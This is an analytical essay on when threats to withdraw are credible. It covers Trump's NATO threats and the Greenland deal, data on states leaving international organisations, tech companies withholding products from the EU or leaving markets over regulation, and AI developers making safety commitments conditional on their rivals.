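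Trump announced a deal on Greenland on 18 September and signed it with the leaders of Denmark and Greenland four days later. It amends a 1951 agreement that already gave the United States sweeping military rights on the island. The deal strengthens US access and allows a larger US military presence, but Greenland remains part of the Danish kingdom. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November and Denmark's on 19 November, according to Friedman (2026), in *Trump Signals Rethink On US Troop Cuts In Europe After Greenland Deal*.

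A week later Trump complained again about the allies' conduct over Iran, but said that "we got Greenland" and that this had made him "feel a little bit differently". This is unusually direct evidence that a concession affected a threat. It doesn't prove that the threat produced the concession, because American officials had also made less drastic arguments, and Denmark had its own good reasons to want the question of ownership settled. Denmark gave up much less than Trump had demanded, though he presented the outcome as a triumph.

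It is unclear what the allies got in return. Hegseth was due to receive a final recommendation on troops on 6 November. Fakti's *Trump* (2026) reports that Trump and Rutte discussed American forces "in great detail" when they met on 25 November, but their joint statement announced no decision. Trump affirmed his commitment to Article 5 in a telephone call on 29 November, according to the Polish president's office. When a reporter asked him on 2 December whether he would defend NATO's members under Article 5, he replied that they knew what had to happen and turned to their spending, according to ERR's *Trump hoidus NATO kaitsekohustuse kinnitamisest* (2026). A few hours earlier, Rubio had said that NATO was stronger than ever.

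### Did Trump raise spending, or did Russia?

The timing of the allies' higher defence spending only partly supports Trump's claim to the credit for it. NATO's members adopted the 2% target as a firm aim in September 2014, months after Russia seized Crimea and more than two years before Trump took office. The combined defence spending of the European members and Canada then rose every year, but by no more than about 6% after inflation in any year up to 2022, including during his first term. After Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, spending rose by roughly 10% in 2023 and almost 20% in 2024, while Joe Biden was president. Friedman reports that it rose by nearly 20% again in 2025.

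So the acceleration came before Trump's return, and there was no obvious jump in the figures after his first-term threats. In 2024, some governments may already have been preparing for his possible return. That February, while campaigning, he said he would encourage Russia to do "whatever the hell they want" to allies that didn't pay enough.

Geography also suggests that Russia is a cause of higher defence spending. Poland and the Baltic states spend the largest shares of their income on defence, while Spain, at the other end of the continent, refused to accept the 5% target. But the countries nearest to Russia would also suffer most if the United States left, so they have the strongest reason to respond to either danger. The two causes can't be fully separated, because a threat to leave an alliance frightens its members only if they face an enemy.

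Trump's influence is easiest to see in the 5% target. The allies adopted it more than three years into Russia's war, and no NATO government had seriously proposed such a figure before he did. The target is also lenient, since only 3.5% of GDP has to go to core military needs, the rest can go to things such as infrastructure, and the deadline falls six years after his term ends. Russia's war probably explains most of the money spent so far, while Trump's influence explains much of the promise to spend more later.

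Higher spending is also ambiguous as a concession, because a government may spend more to persuade the United States to stay or because it expects the United States to leave. Germany's response in early 2025 looks more like preparation for a departure. Friedrich Merz, about to become chancellor, said that Europe had to achieve independence from the United States, and within weeks the German parliament had loosened the country's borrowing limits to pay for defence.

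### Comparing the three cases

| | United States, 1953–54 | North Korea, 1993–2003 | United States, 2018–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | Poor while Western Europe was weak | Good, since it had few benefits to lose and would escape inspections | Disputed within the United States |
| Backing-down cost | Small, because Dulles had promised only a reappraisal | Small, because it could suspend its notice and keep it in reserve | Small, because Trump could call many outcomes a success |
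| Assurance | Doubtful, because the EDC was meant to let American troops go home | Very weak | Weak, because new demands followed old ones |

None of the three threateners did much to make it harder for itself to back down. Their partners therefore had to judge what each would gain by leaving, and the results roughly follow the first row. North Korea, by far the weakest of the three, had the most believable threat. It got direct talks and a large aid package from the United States, which had previously refused to deal with it.

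The American outside option in the recent case is hard to rate because Americans disagree about it. In its published strategy, the administration says that Europe should take "primary responsibility for its own conventional defense" so that American forces can turn to other regions. Miller and colleagues argue that a pullback would weaken American partnerships everywhere, but the threat's credibility depends on what the people in charge believe. If they would prefer to withdraw most of their troops whatever Europe does, the threat is close to what Schelling calls a warning. Europe could then easily believe it but would have little reason to concede, because conceding wouldn't keep the troops there. Miller and colleagues suspect that the Pentagon's review is only cover for a decision already made.

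Trump's softening after the Greenland deal is some evidence against this suspicion. But the allies also have evidence that concessions don't satisfy him for long. They accepted his spending target in June 2025, and within a year he was threatening to leave over a war outside the treaty's area. According to Antena 3, when a reporter asked him in June 2026 what he wanted from the allies, he said he only wanted their loyalty. The allies could never finish meeting that demand, whereas the American demand over postal rates in 2019 was much easier to satisfy.

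Threatening to leave an alliance can do harm even if the threatener stays. NATO deters an attack only as long as Russia believes the United States would respond. ERR, citing the Turkey-based news channel Clash Report, notes that Trump's ambiguity may keep allied spending rising but also lets Russia test the US promise to defend its allies. Dulles did milder harm of this kind in 1953, when his warning made a quarrel among the allies front-page news. Members of a trade or postal agreement can argue publicly about who might leave without inviting an attack.

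## How often do threats to leave international organizations work?

South Korea, NATO and the Universal Postal Union are well-known cases and may not be typical. Two groups of political scientists have counted exits and exit threats across many organisations. They found that states rarely leave, but their counts don't show how often a threat to leave gets a state what it wants.

### Two counts

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas relied largely on news reports for their dataset, which covers 198 countries and 534 international organisations from 1914 to 2022. To be included, they explain in Good Authority, an organisation must have a founding treaty, at least three member states and an independent secretariat. NATO and the Postal Union qualify, but treaties without a permanent headquarters don't, which would rule out North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

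They found 387 withdrawals, or three to four a year, by 127 countries from 90 organisations. In another 101 cases, the other members suspended a country. Withdrawals have not become more common in recent years, although there are now many more organisations to leave. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, but only six meet the definition.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas judge that two thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change. Their *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) describes leaving as brinkmanship, which states often turn to when ordinary persuasion has failed. Their *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) reports that about half of the countries that withdraw later return, while an earlier article of theirs puts the share at 40%.

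The 2026 paper also says that "by some calculations", states don't carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. In an interview, Vabulas put the figure at 80% (Khan 2025, *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"*). If all 387 withdrawals had followed threats, these figures would imply roughly 1,900 to 3,900 threats.

The second dataset, from Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025), is much smaller and covers regional organisations, such as the European Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Their book draws on 123 exit threats between 1945 and 2022, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Publication* (2025), and Tverskoi puts the number of organisations at 73. States left these organisations more than 50 times in the same period. If each departure had followed a separate threat, states would have carried out at least 40% of their threats. But some states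 may have left without threatening to, so the share could be much lower. The two research teams may also differ in how much loose talk of leaving they count as a threat.

Panke and colleagues mainly ask why some states threaten to leave more often than others. They argue that states make more threats when they have fewer ways to influence what an organisation does. This fits Daßler and colleagues' finding that exit clauses are rarer in organisations where every member has a veto. Panke and colleagues also argue that a dissatisfied state may not threaten to leave if it still supports the organisation, either because it gets something it values from membership or because it feels a more general attachment. This attachment resembles what Hirschman called loyalty.

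### Why the 90% figure doesn't show that threats are bluffs

A state that gets what it demanded will usually stay, so anyone who counts only departures will record its threat as not carried out. The table shows three invented sets of 100 threats. In each set, states carry out only ten.

| Outcome | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others grant the demand | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Others refuse and the threatener stays | 0 | 50 | 90 |
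| Others refuse and the threatener leaves | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In set A, 90% of threats worked, and every state that was refused left. In set C, no threat worked, and 90% of the states that made one backed down. States carried out 10% of their threats in both sets, so that figure alone can't distinguish them.

A partner deciding whether to refuse needs to know how often states leave after a refusal. States left after every refusal in set A, 17% of refusals in set B and 10% in set C. With the running example's threshold of 20%, a partner that relied on these rates would concede in set A and refuse in sets B and C.

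In the bluffing equilibrium described earlier, threateners carried out 16% of their threats. The other 84% falls between the two figures that Vabulas and her co-author give, though the match means little because the payoffs in the example were invented. But the example shows that a figure like this can combine two different outcomes. The partner granted 20% of the threats, and the threateners abandoned 64%. If the penalty for backing down had been high enough to rule out bluffing, threateners would have carried out none of their threats, because the partner would have granted them all.

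### Telling a concession from a retreat

In 1959 several whaling countries threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission because of changes to its quotas. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that Britain and Japan withdrew their threats when the commission adjusted its policies. Counting only departures would make both threats look like failures, although both countries won changes. The Netherlands did leave, but rejoined in 1962 after the commission made reforms.

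In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan spent decades trying to get the moratorium lifted and announced in 2018 that it would leave. By then Japan was asking the members that opposed whaling to give up the policy they cared about most, so they had little reason to agree just to keep Japan in the commission.

Threats to leave the International Criminal Court (ICC) ended for more varied reasons. Vabulas told Khan that countries drop their threats after a change of heart, a change of government or some progress in talks. Of these, only progress in talks suggests a concession. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave without parliament's approval, and a new president of The Gambia cancelled his predecessor's notice. Kenya stayed but remained hostile to the ICC. Burundi completed its withdrawal in 2017, after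 the ICC had turned its attention to human rights abuses there. Vabulas thinks that countries that leave are often trying to escape accountability. The ICC had little to offer such governments, because it could hardly promise them immunity in return for staying.

To separate concessions from retreats, researchers would have to record what each state demanded, what the other members changed before it dropped the threat, and whether the state's government changed in the meantime. They would also have to judge what the other members would have done without the threat, which is difficult even in well-documented cases. The Postal Union's members were already considering new rates when the United States gave notice, and NATO's members were also worried about Russia.

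Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas addressed this question in a 2023 article, *When Do Withdrawal Threats Achieve Reform in Intergovernmental Organizations?* Citing that article in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), they write that the conditions under which threats and withdrawals lead to change are "quite nuanced". They add that important states don't always get what they want by withdrawing, and that the losses from leaving limit which states can credibly threaten to go.

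### Which threats get into the data

Even a complete record of public threats would be a biased sample, because partners tend to give in to the threats they believe and refuse the ones they doubt. In set B, states left after 17% of refusals, but that rate might have been much higher if their partners had also refused the 40 threats they gave in to. A government that relied on the 17% figure could badly underestimate the risk of refusing a more believable threat. Datasets built from news reports also miss threats that governments make in private or never need to make.

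States that leave are also atypical. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a state is more likely to withdraw when its preferences, measured mainly by United Nations votes, have moved away from those of the other members. Such a state has more to complain about, but the other members are less likely to want what it wants. Many completed withdrawals therefore probably followed demands that never had much chance of being met.

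States that are losing power are also more likely to leave. Powell's account of shifting power would predict this, because rising states can wait for a better deal.

Governments with populist leaders may complain more loudly about international organisations, but they haven't left them at a higher rate than other governments, according to Good Authority. Other members might reasonably discount the extra complaints, but populist governments could also have stayed because their complaints won more concessions.

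### What a state loses by leaving

A threat to leave is harder to believe if leaving would hurt the threatener badly. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that after a country withdraws, analysts tend to see it as a greater political risk and investors have less confidence in it. It is also less likely to win a non-permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with it. These losses vary with the reputations the country and the organisation already had.

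States that left economic organisations, which make up more than half of the total, had limited material losses on average. The researchers had expected this, partly because a state can choose to leave when it has little to lose and can often replace what the organisation provided.

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt studied how leaving a treaty affects later treaties, using United Nations records of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. In 222 cases, a state was the first to leave a treaty on its own while the others remained bound by it. Schmidt compared the remaining members with similar states that had never belonged to the treaty, and counted how many of the leaver's other agreements each group went on to join.

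In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer of these agreements than expected from the comparison. A typical treaty had about 25 members, which together would have been expected to make 368 such ratifications but made about 29 fewer. States outside the treaty didn't change their behaviour.

Schmidt concludes that leaving damages a state's relations with the partners it leaves, rather than giving it a general reputation for unreliability. Withdrawals are public, so a general reputation would have made outsiders more cautious too. Exits that attracted more attention did more damage, and only exits from economic and security treaties reduced cooperation on other subjects. The lost Security Council seats seem to suggest a wider loss of reputation, because nearly every country votes in those elections, but the voters include the leaver's former partners, who may be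 numerous if the organisation was large.

An effect of 7.9% is unlikely to stop a government that badly wants to leave, though it could matter in a close decision. A partner who judges a threat by the average losses may also underestimate how much the threatening state would lose by leaving, because those averages come from states that chose to leave. States that expected to lose much more would probably have stayed.

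Backing down can also damage a state's reputation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that countries avoid threatening to leave too often because others would stop believing them. A state that expects to need the threat again therefore has some reason not to make it now, even if nobody at home would punish it for backing down.

### Leaving and coming back

The United States gave notice in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and has since announced a third departure that takes effect on 31 December 2026. When it returned in 2003, it pointed to UNESCO's budget cuts and changes in hiring, which suggests that its absence had achieved something, but it also wanted international support for the Iraq war. In 2023 it saw better management at UNESCO and wanted to stop China from gaining influence there.

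A threat to leave can be credible if the member could later return, even when a threat to leave for good would not be. In the running example, leaving was permanent and worth 3 in total, compared with 4 for staying. Suppose these totals come from yearly payoffs of 0.3 outside and 0.4 inside, or 0.6 inside with the guarantee, and each year's payoff is worth 0.9 times as much as the previous year's. A member that left for three years and returned on the old terms would get about 3.7 in total. If it returned with the guarantee, it would get about 5.2. It would therefore prefer to leave if it saw more than about a 19% chance that its absence would win the guarantee.

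However, a short absence also does the partner less harm. Its loss of 10 from a permanent departure amounts to 1 a year, or about 2.7 over three years. If it expects the member to come back on the old terms, it should concede only when it thinks the chance of departure is above 74%. A record of leaving and returning can therefore make a state's threats easier to believe while giving its partners less reason to concede.

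### What happens to the members that stay

The remaining members have more reason to fear a departure if the organisation might not survive it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 ceased to operate without a successor. On average, neither a withdrawal nor the number of members leaving had a clear effect on an organisation's risk of ending this way.

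Founding members were an exception. The estimates imply that an organisation was about five times as likely to die in the year after a founder announced its departure, though the data are consistent with anything from about 1.4 to 20 times. Fewer than 1% of organisations die in a normal year, so even a fivefold increase leaves the risk below 4%.

A founder may also leave because the organisation is already failing. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council, which tried to keep up the price of tin, when they did not sign a new agreement in 1982. New technology had already reduced demand for tin. By 1985 the council could no longer support the price, and it ceased to exist in 1990. It might well have failed even if both countries had stayed.

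Organisations tended to survive longer after losing an economically powerful member. Of the 51 that lost one, only five died. The statistical estimate is extreme, almost certainly because none of them died in the year after the member announced it was leaving, so it can't show how much the departures helped, if they did. Powerful states may simply belong to organisations that are more likely to survive anyway. But the International Bauxite Association, a group of aluminium ore producers, collapsed within a few years of losing Australia, the source of 30% of the world's bauxite.

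The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), and its departure removed a quarter of the budget. UNIDO cut staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money, but the United States did not return. Britain left in 2012, and eight other countries followed over the next five years.

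Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most withdrawals do not start such a chain, though others are more likely to follow when a powerful state leaves. A painful departure can also discourage other members from leaving. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, the other governments refused to accommodate it, and support for integration rose in other member countries. This fits Stefanie Walter's argument that refusal deters others from leaving, although voters could also see how hard the process was for Britain whatever terms it got.

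Panke and colleagues find in their case studies that regional organisations often respond to exits and exit threats by strengthening their institutions. Whether an organisation does so depends on how much pressure it is under, on outside opportunities, and on how power and preferences are distributed among its members. But the other members may strengthen the organisation in a way that the member threatening to leave opposed, so a stronger organisation does not necessarily mean that the threat worked.

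The remaining members may sometimes gain from a departure. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the World Health Organization's members might not have agreed on their recent pandemic treaty if the United States had still been taking part in the negotiations. This is speculation, and the WHO also lost American money and expertise. But if a member has been blocking what the others want, they have little reason to make concessions to keep it.

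## Can an AI company credibly threaten to leave a market over regulation?

A state that leaves an international organisation usually stops paying dues, whereas a company that leaves a market loses its revenue there, and its rivals can take its customers. But the company seldom has to give long notice, and it can withhold a single product while still selling the rest. The guarantee it wants is usually an exemption, a later deadline or a change in the rule.

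### What the company and the regulator would lose

Suppose a company makes a profit of 10 a year in a market, and complying with a new rule would cost it 3 a year. It would make 7 by complying and nothing by leaving, so its threat to leave is not credible. The threat would become credible only if complying cost more than the 10 in profit it would lose by leaving.

Now suppose the rule applies only to companies that offer a certain new product, and that the product would add 1 to this company's profit. The company would earn 8 (10 + 1 − 3) if it launched the product and complied, and 10 if it withheld the product. So it can credibly threaten to withhold the product, although it would never leave the market.

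A company may also fear that complying with a rule will lead other governments to copy it. If complying creates an even chance of losing another 16 elsewhere, the average cost of complying rises to 11, and the company would rather leave. This threat is easiest to believe in a small market, where the company would give up little profit by leaving and has a lot to protect elsewhere.

The regulator will give way only if it values the company's presence more than the rule. Suppose the rule is worth 4 to the public and the company's service is worth 10. If nobody could replace the service, the regulator should concede. If rivals could replace 80% of its value, the public would lose only 2, and the regulator should refuse. The rivals would also gain the company's customers, which gives them more reason to accept the rule. This argument fails if the rule is so burdensome that every supplier would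 leave, since nobody would then replace the service.

### OpenAI's two-day threat

On 24 May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company might "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't comply with the new rules (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). He worried that the law would class general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT as "high-risk", which would bring much heavier duties.

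The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, replied the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", as Malay Mail (2023) reported. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, also used the word blackmail. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to operate in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

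Altman could fairly say that he had only given what Schelling calls a warning, since a company that can't comply with a law has to leave. But OpenAI had just shown that it would work hard to comply. At the end of March, Italy's privacy regulator had ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and was back within a month. The Decoder (2023) commented that OpenAI had never planned to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

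The final Act, adopted in 2024, gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of treating them all as high-risk. The threat probably had little to do with this, because committees of the European Parliament had already voted for separate duties on 11 May, before Altman spoke, and OpenAI had been arguing its case to officials since 2022.

### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have been much more willing to hold back single products than to leave a market. Apple has held back products in disputes over the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rival products work with theirs, and Meta has in disputes over privacy law.

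| Product | What the company wanted | Withheld from the EU | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, a chatbot | To train its models on Europeans' public posts | June 2024 to March 2025 | None, though regulators issued guidance |
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, on iPhones | Certainty about what access it had to give rivals | June 2024 to March 2025 | None |
| Live Translation on Apple's AirPods | Looser terms for sharing the feature | September to December 2025 | None |
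| Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, on iPhones and iPads | 18 months to open the system to rivals | From September 2026 | None by early November |

Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, about its training plans in March 2024, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). In June the regulator asked Meta to wait. The company agreed, but said that without local information it could offer only "a second-rate experience" and so couldn't launch its chatbot in Europe, according to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024).

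Nine months later Meta launched a limited version of its chatbot anyway. *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* (McKay) notes that this version offered only chat, in six languages, and that Meta had not used EU users' data to train it. Meta was giving up customers while it waited, and rival chatbots were already available. Meta was able to train on Europeans' public posts from May 2025, after European regulators had agreed on general criteria and Meta had revised its plan. Both sides moved, but the regulators did so by clarifying the law, which they might well have done even if Meta had launched its chatbot on time.

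Meta also announced in July 2024 that it would keep future models that handle both images and text out of the EU. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that Meta wanted to avoid fines or bans under privacy law, and that it still released the text-only Llama 3.1 there. Meta gives away the Llama models, so it had little direct revenue to lose. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still excluded companies based in the EU.

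Apple blamed "regulatory uncertainties" for its first delay, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). It offered the same features on Macs in Europe because the DMA's access rules covered iPhones and iPads but not Macs (Fortune, 2024). European Mac users have the same privacy rights as iPhone users, so the access rules probably caused the delay.

In September 2025 Apple asked the EU to repeal the Digital Markets Act or scale it back. The next day a spokesman for the European Commission, which enforces the law, said the Commission had "absolutely no intention" of repealing it, according to Fortune (2025). Apple's *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025) said the list of delayed features would probably get longer, which is a milder threat than leaving. It also said Apple could be "forced to stop shipping our products in the EU" if it shared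 new features too early, but there it was describing a penalty that regulators might impose.

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* that European iPhones and iPads would not get Siri AI that autumn. Apple argued that the Commission's reading of the law would force it to give any rival assistant access to users' messages and files and control over their apps. It had proposed launching Siri AI at once and, over 18 months, introducing a go-between called the Trusted System Agent to let rival assistants use the same features more safely. The Commission refused. Its spokesman said the decision to delay was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that Apple had simply asked for an exemption, according to Euronews (2026).

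Both accounts can be true. The DMA does not forbid Siri AI, but launching it on the iPhone would trigger a duty that Apple considers too dangerous or too expensive.

Talks have continued since then, including a video call on 30 June between Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). Pplware's *Não está fácil! Apple e UE já se reuniram 250 vezes* puts the number of meetings at 250. In early November, *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reported that there was still no agreement or launch date.

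The Commission has some reason to wait. The first two delays ended after Apple did more engineering, without any change in the law. MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 Expands Live Translation on AirPods to EU* (2025) notes that Apple had said it needed extra time to comply. But in September 2025 Apple was still keeping iPhone Mirroring, which lets people use their phone from their Mac, out of Europe a year after launching it elsewhere.

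It is also hard to tell how much Apple is giving up. Siri AI is unfinished and doesn't yet work in German, and mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* suggests that Apple may be blaming the EU for a delay it needed anyway. If so, Apple gives up little by withholding it this year, and the Commission can't infer much from that about what Apple will do once the product is ready.

### Paying for news in Australia and Canada

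Two earlier disputes went further. Australia and Canada wanted Google and Meta (Facebook until October 2021) to pay news publishers whose work appeared on their platforms. The companies did not want to pay for links or have arbitrators set the price.

| Company | Threat | What it did | Change in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Australia | To close its search engine there | Stayed, and signed deals with publishers | Shared in the changes below |
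| Facebook, Australia | To block news | Blocked it for about eight days in February 2021 | The government amended the bill |
| Google, Canada | To remove links to Canadian news | Stayed, and agreed to pay C$100 million a year | The government fixed the sum and let Google deal with one group of publishers |
| Meta, Canada | To block news | Blocked it from August 2023, and was still doing so more than two years later | None that brought news back |

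Google's threat in Australia was the largest and the least believable. By leaving, Google would have lost all its search advertising in the country. Microsoft quickly offered to expand its search engine, Bing, and said it would accept the rules. Google may have been worried about setting a precedent by accepting them, since other governments were watching. But within a month of the threat, it was signing deals with Australia's biggest publishers.

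Facebook's threat was much easier to carry out. It said that news made up only about 4% of what Australians saw in their feeds, so it could remove news and keep nearly all its advertising. When it removed news, it also blocked the pages of health departments and emergency services, which made the block worse for the public and more embarrassing for Facebook. The amended law required the government to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the code to it, and to give the platform a month's notice. Facebook restored news and made its own deals, and the government never applied the code to either company.

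The settlement broke down in March 2024, when Meta said it would not renew its Australian deals. That December the government announced plans for a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers. The charge would apply whether or not a platform carried news, so Meta could no longer avoid paying by blocking news. A regulator can thus weaken a company's threat to withhold a product by writing a rule that applies even if the company withholds it.

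Canada's law applied only to platforms that made news available, a weakness that this plan was meant to correct. Meta could avoid paying by blocking news, so it would have done that however small the payment. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated a year later that Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Much of the damage fell on the publishers the law was supposed to help, but the government still didn't give Meta the exemption it wanted. Google had more reason to compromise, because people expect a search engine to find news. Officials had estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million a year, so its threat may have saved it about C$72 million a year.

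### Refusing to sign a voluntary code

A company can also stay in a market and obey the law but refuse to join a voluntary arrangement that accompanies the law. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which gives companies that sign it a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice on 18 July. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Meta didn't offer to sign if the Commission changed something, so its refusal wasn't a conditional threat. Refusing also gave Meta only a little more freedom. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) points out that Meta would still have to find its own way of complying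 with the law. The Commission had also warned that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information.

Signatories could opt out of individual chapters. At the end of July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Refusing part of the code harms both the company and the code less than refusing all of it. The Commission still got xAI's commitments on safety, though not on the other chapters.

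Neither decision changed the code. Meta's main rivals weakened its position by joining. OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had said they would sign, and so had Anthropic, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice*. If all of them had refused, nobody would have used the Commission's code.

### When the regulator can exclude the company

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models, order corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

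Because the limit on fines depends on worldwide turnover, a fine can exceed a company's entire EU profit. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion and makes a profit of €1 billion a year in the EU. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €1.5 billion. If complying costs €0.3 billion, the company makes €0.7 billion if it complies and loses €0.5 billion if it ignores the rule and is fined. It would make no EU profit if it left, so it complies, and its threat to leave is still not credible.

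But suppose the rule is so unclear that an honest attempt to comply has a 50% chance of ending in the full fine. The company would then lose €0.05 billion on average by complying, so it would do better to leave. Companies have an interest in exaggerating how unclear a rule is, but a regulator can make their threats to leave harder to believe by explaining clearly what it wants.

The regulator's threats have to be credible too. If the Commission shut out a model that thousands of European businesses use, it would hurt those businesses as well as the developer. It may also struggle to build a case, since its evaluation unit started work with 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Threats of smaller steps, such as an order to fix one feature, are easier to believe.

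Governments can more easily ban a product when its harm is obvious and people can do without it. In early 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, after people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January. Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026) describes both responses.

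### Competition between jurisdictions

A company's customers in America and Asia don't by themselves make leaving Europe more attractive, because it has them whether it leaves or stays. They do so only if the company can use the resources it frees up in Europe to serve other markets. An AI company that is short of computing power might be able to do this. Suppose it makes 10 in Europe but could make 8 by using the same chips to serve customers elsewhere. It would then lose only 2 by leaving, so a rule that costs it 3 would be enough to drive it out. If it has chips to spare, it would lose the full 10.

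Governments also compete for offices, research laboratories and data centres. A company can move these without giving up any customers, so a threat to move them is often easier to believe than a threat to stop selling. But moving them out of Europe wouldn't free a company from the AI Act, which applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based.

OpenAI, which is based in California, needed the agreement of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that executives had discussed leaving the state, and OpenAI denied any such plan. When Bonta announced in October that he would not oppose the restructuring, he said the concessions he had won included a commitment to stay in California. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI wouldn't threaten to leave if the state sued it. Bonta had asked for the assurance,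 and OpenAI apparently thought it would do better by offering one than by threatening to leave.

Fear of falling behind other jurisdictions can also change rules without any company threatening to leave. The largest recent concession in the AI Act delays its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by two campaign groups which found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. The companies' lobbying, which in Hirschman's terms is voice, doesn't fully explain the delay, because the Commission had also missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

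A company's home government may be able to make a stronger threat than the company can. On 27 June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which would have fallen mainly on American companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta. Canada dropped the tax two days later. By then Meta had kept news off Facebook and Instagram in Canada for almost two years without getting what it wanted from the government on news.

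## Can an AI developer make its safety commitments depend on its rivals' guarantees?

Much of what AI developers do to limit the dangers of their most powerful models is voluntary. A developer that spends months on safeguards can lose customers to one that doesn't, so it may want a guarantee from its rivals before it commits.

An AI developer can make a conditional commitment, such as "We will hold back if our rivals are bound too", or a conditional exit threat, such as "We will stop holding back unless our rivals are bound". Holding back can mean delaying a model, limiting who may use it or adding protections before release. Both statements describe the same policy, which is to hold back if and only if the developer's rivals are bound.

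If a developer promises to hold back once its rivals do and they ignore it, nothing changes, and it can say that it offered. A developer that threatens to stop holding back unless its rivals join in is already holding back. If they ignore the threat, it has to take a visible step that makes its models less safe, and then persuade people that the rivals are to blame.

The promise and the threat also require different evidence. A developer that promises to hold back once every rival is bound needs to know that all of them are, which is hard to establish. A developer that threatens to stop holding back if any rival isn't bound needs evidence about only one, and a single product release might provide it. So if nobody can tell what the rivals are doing, the first developer never starts holding back, while the second continues to.

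### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" Anthropic had measures to keep the risks acceptable. A footnote in version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, but the main pledge didn't depend on other developers.

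In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause dangerous AI development. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", although it conceded that this had not happened yet. Anthropic now lists what it will do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

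Three commitments in an appendix do depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
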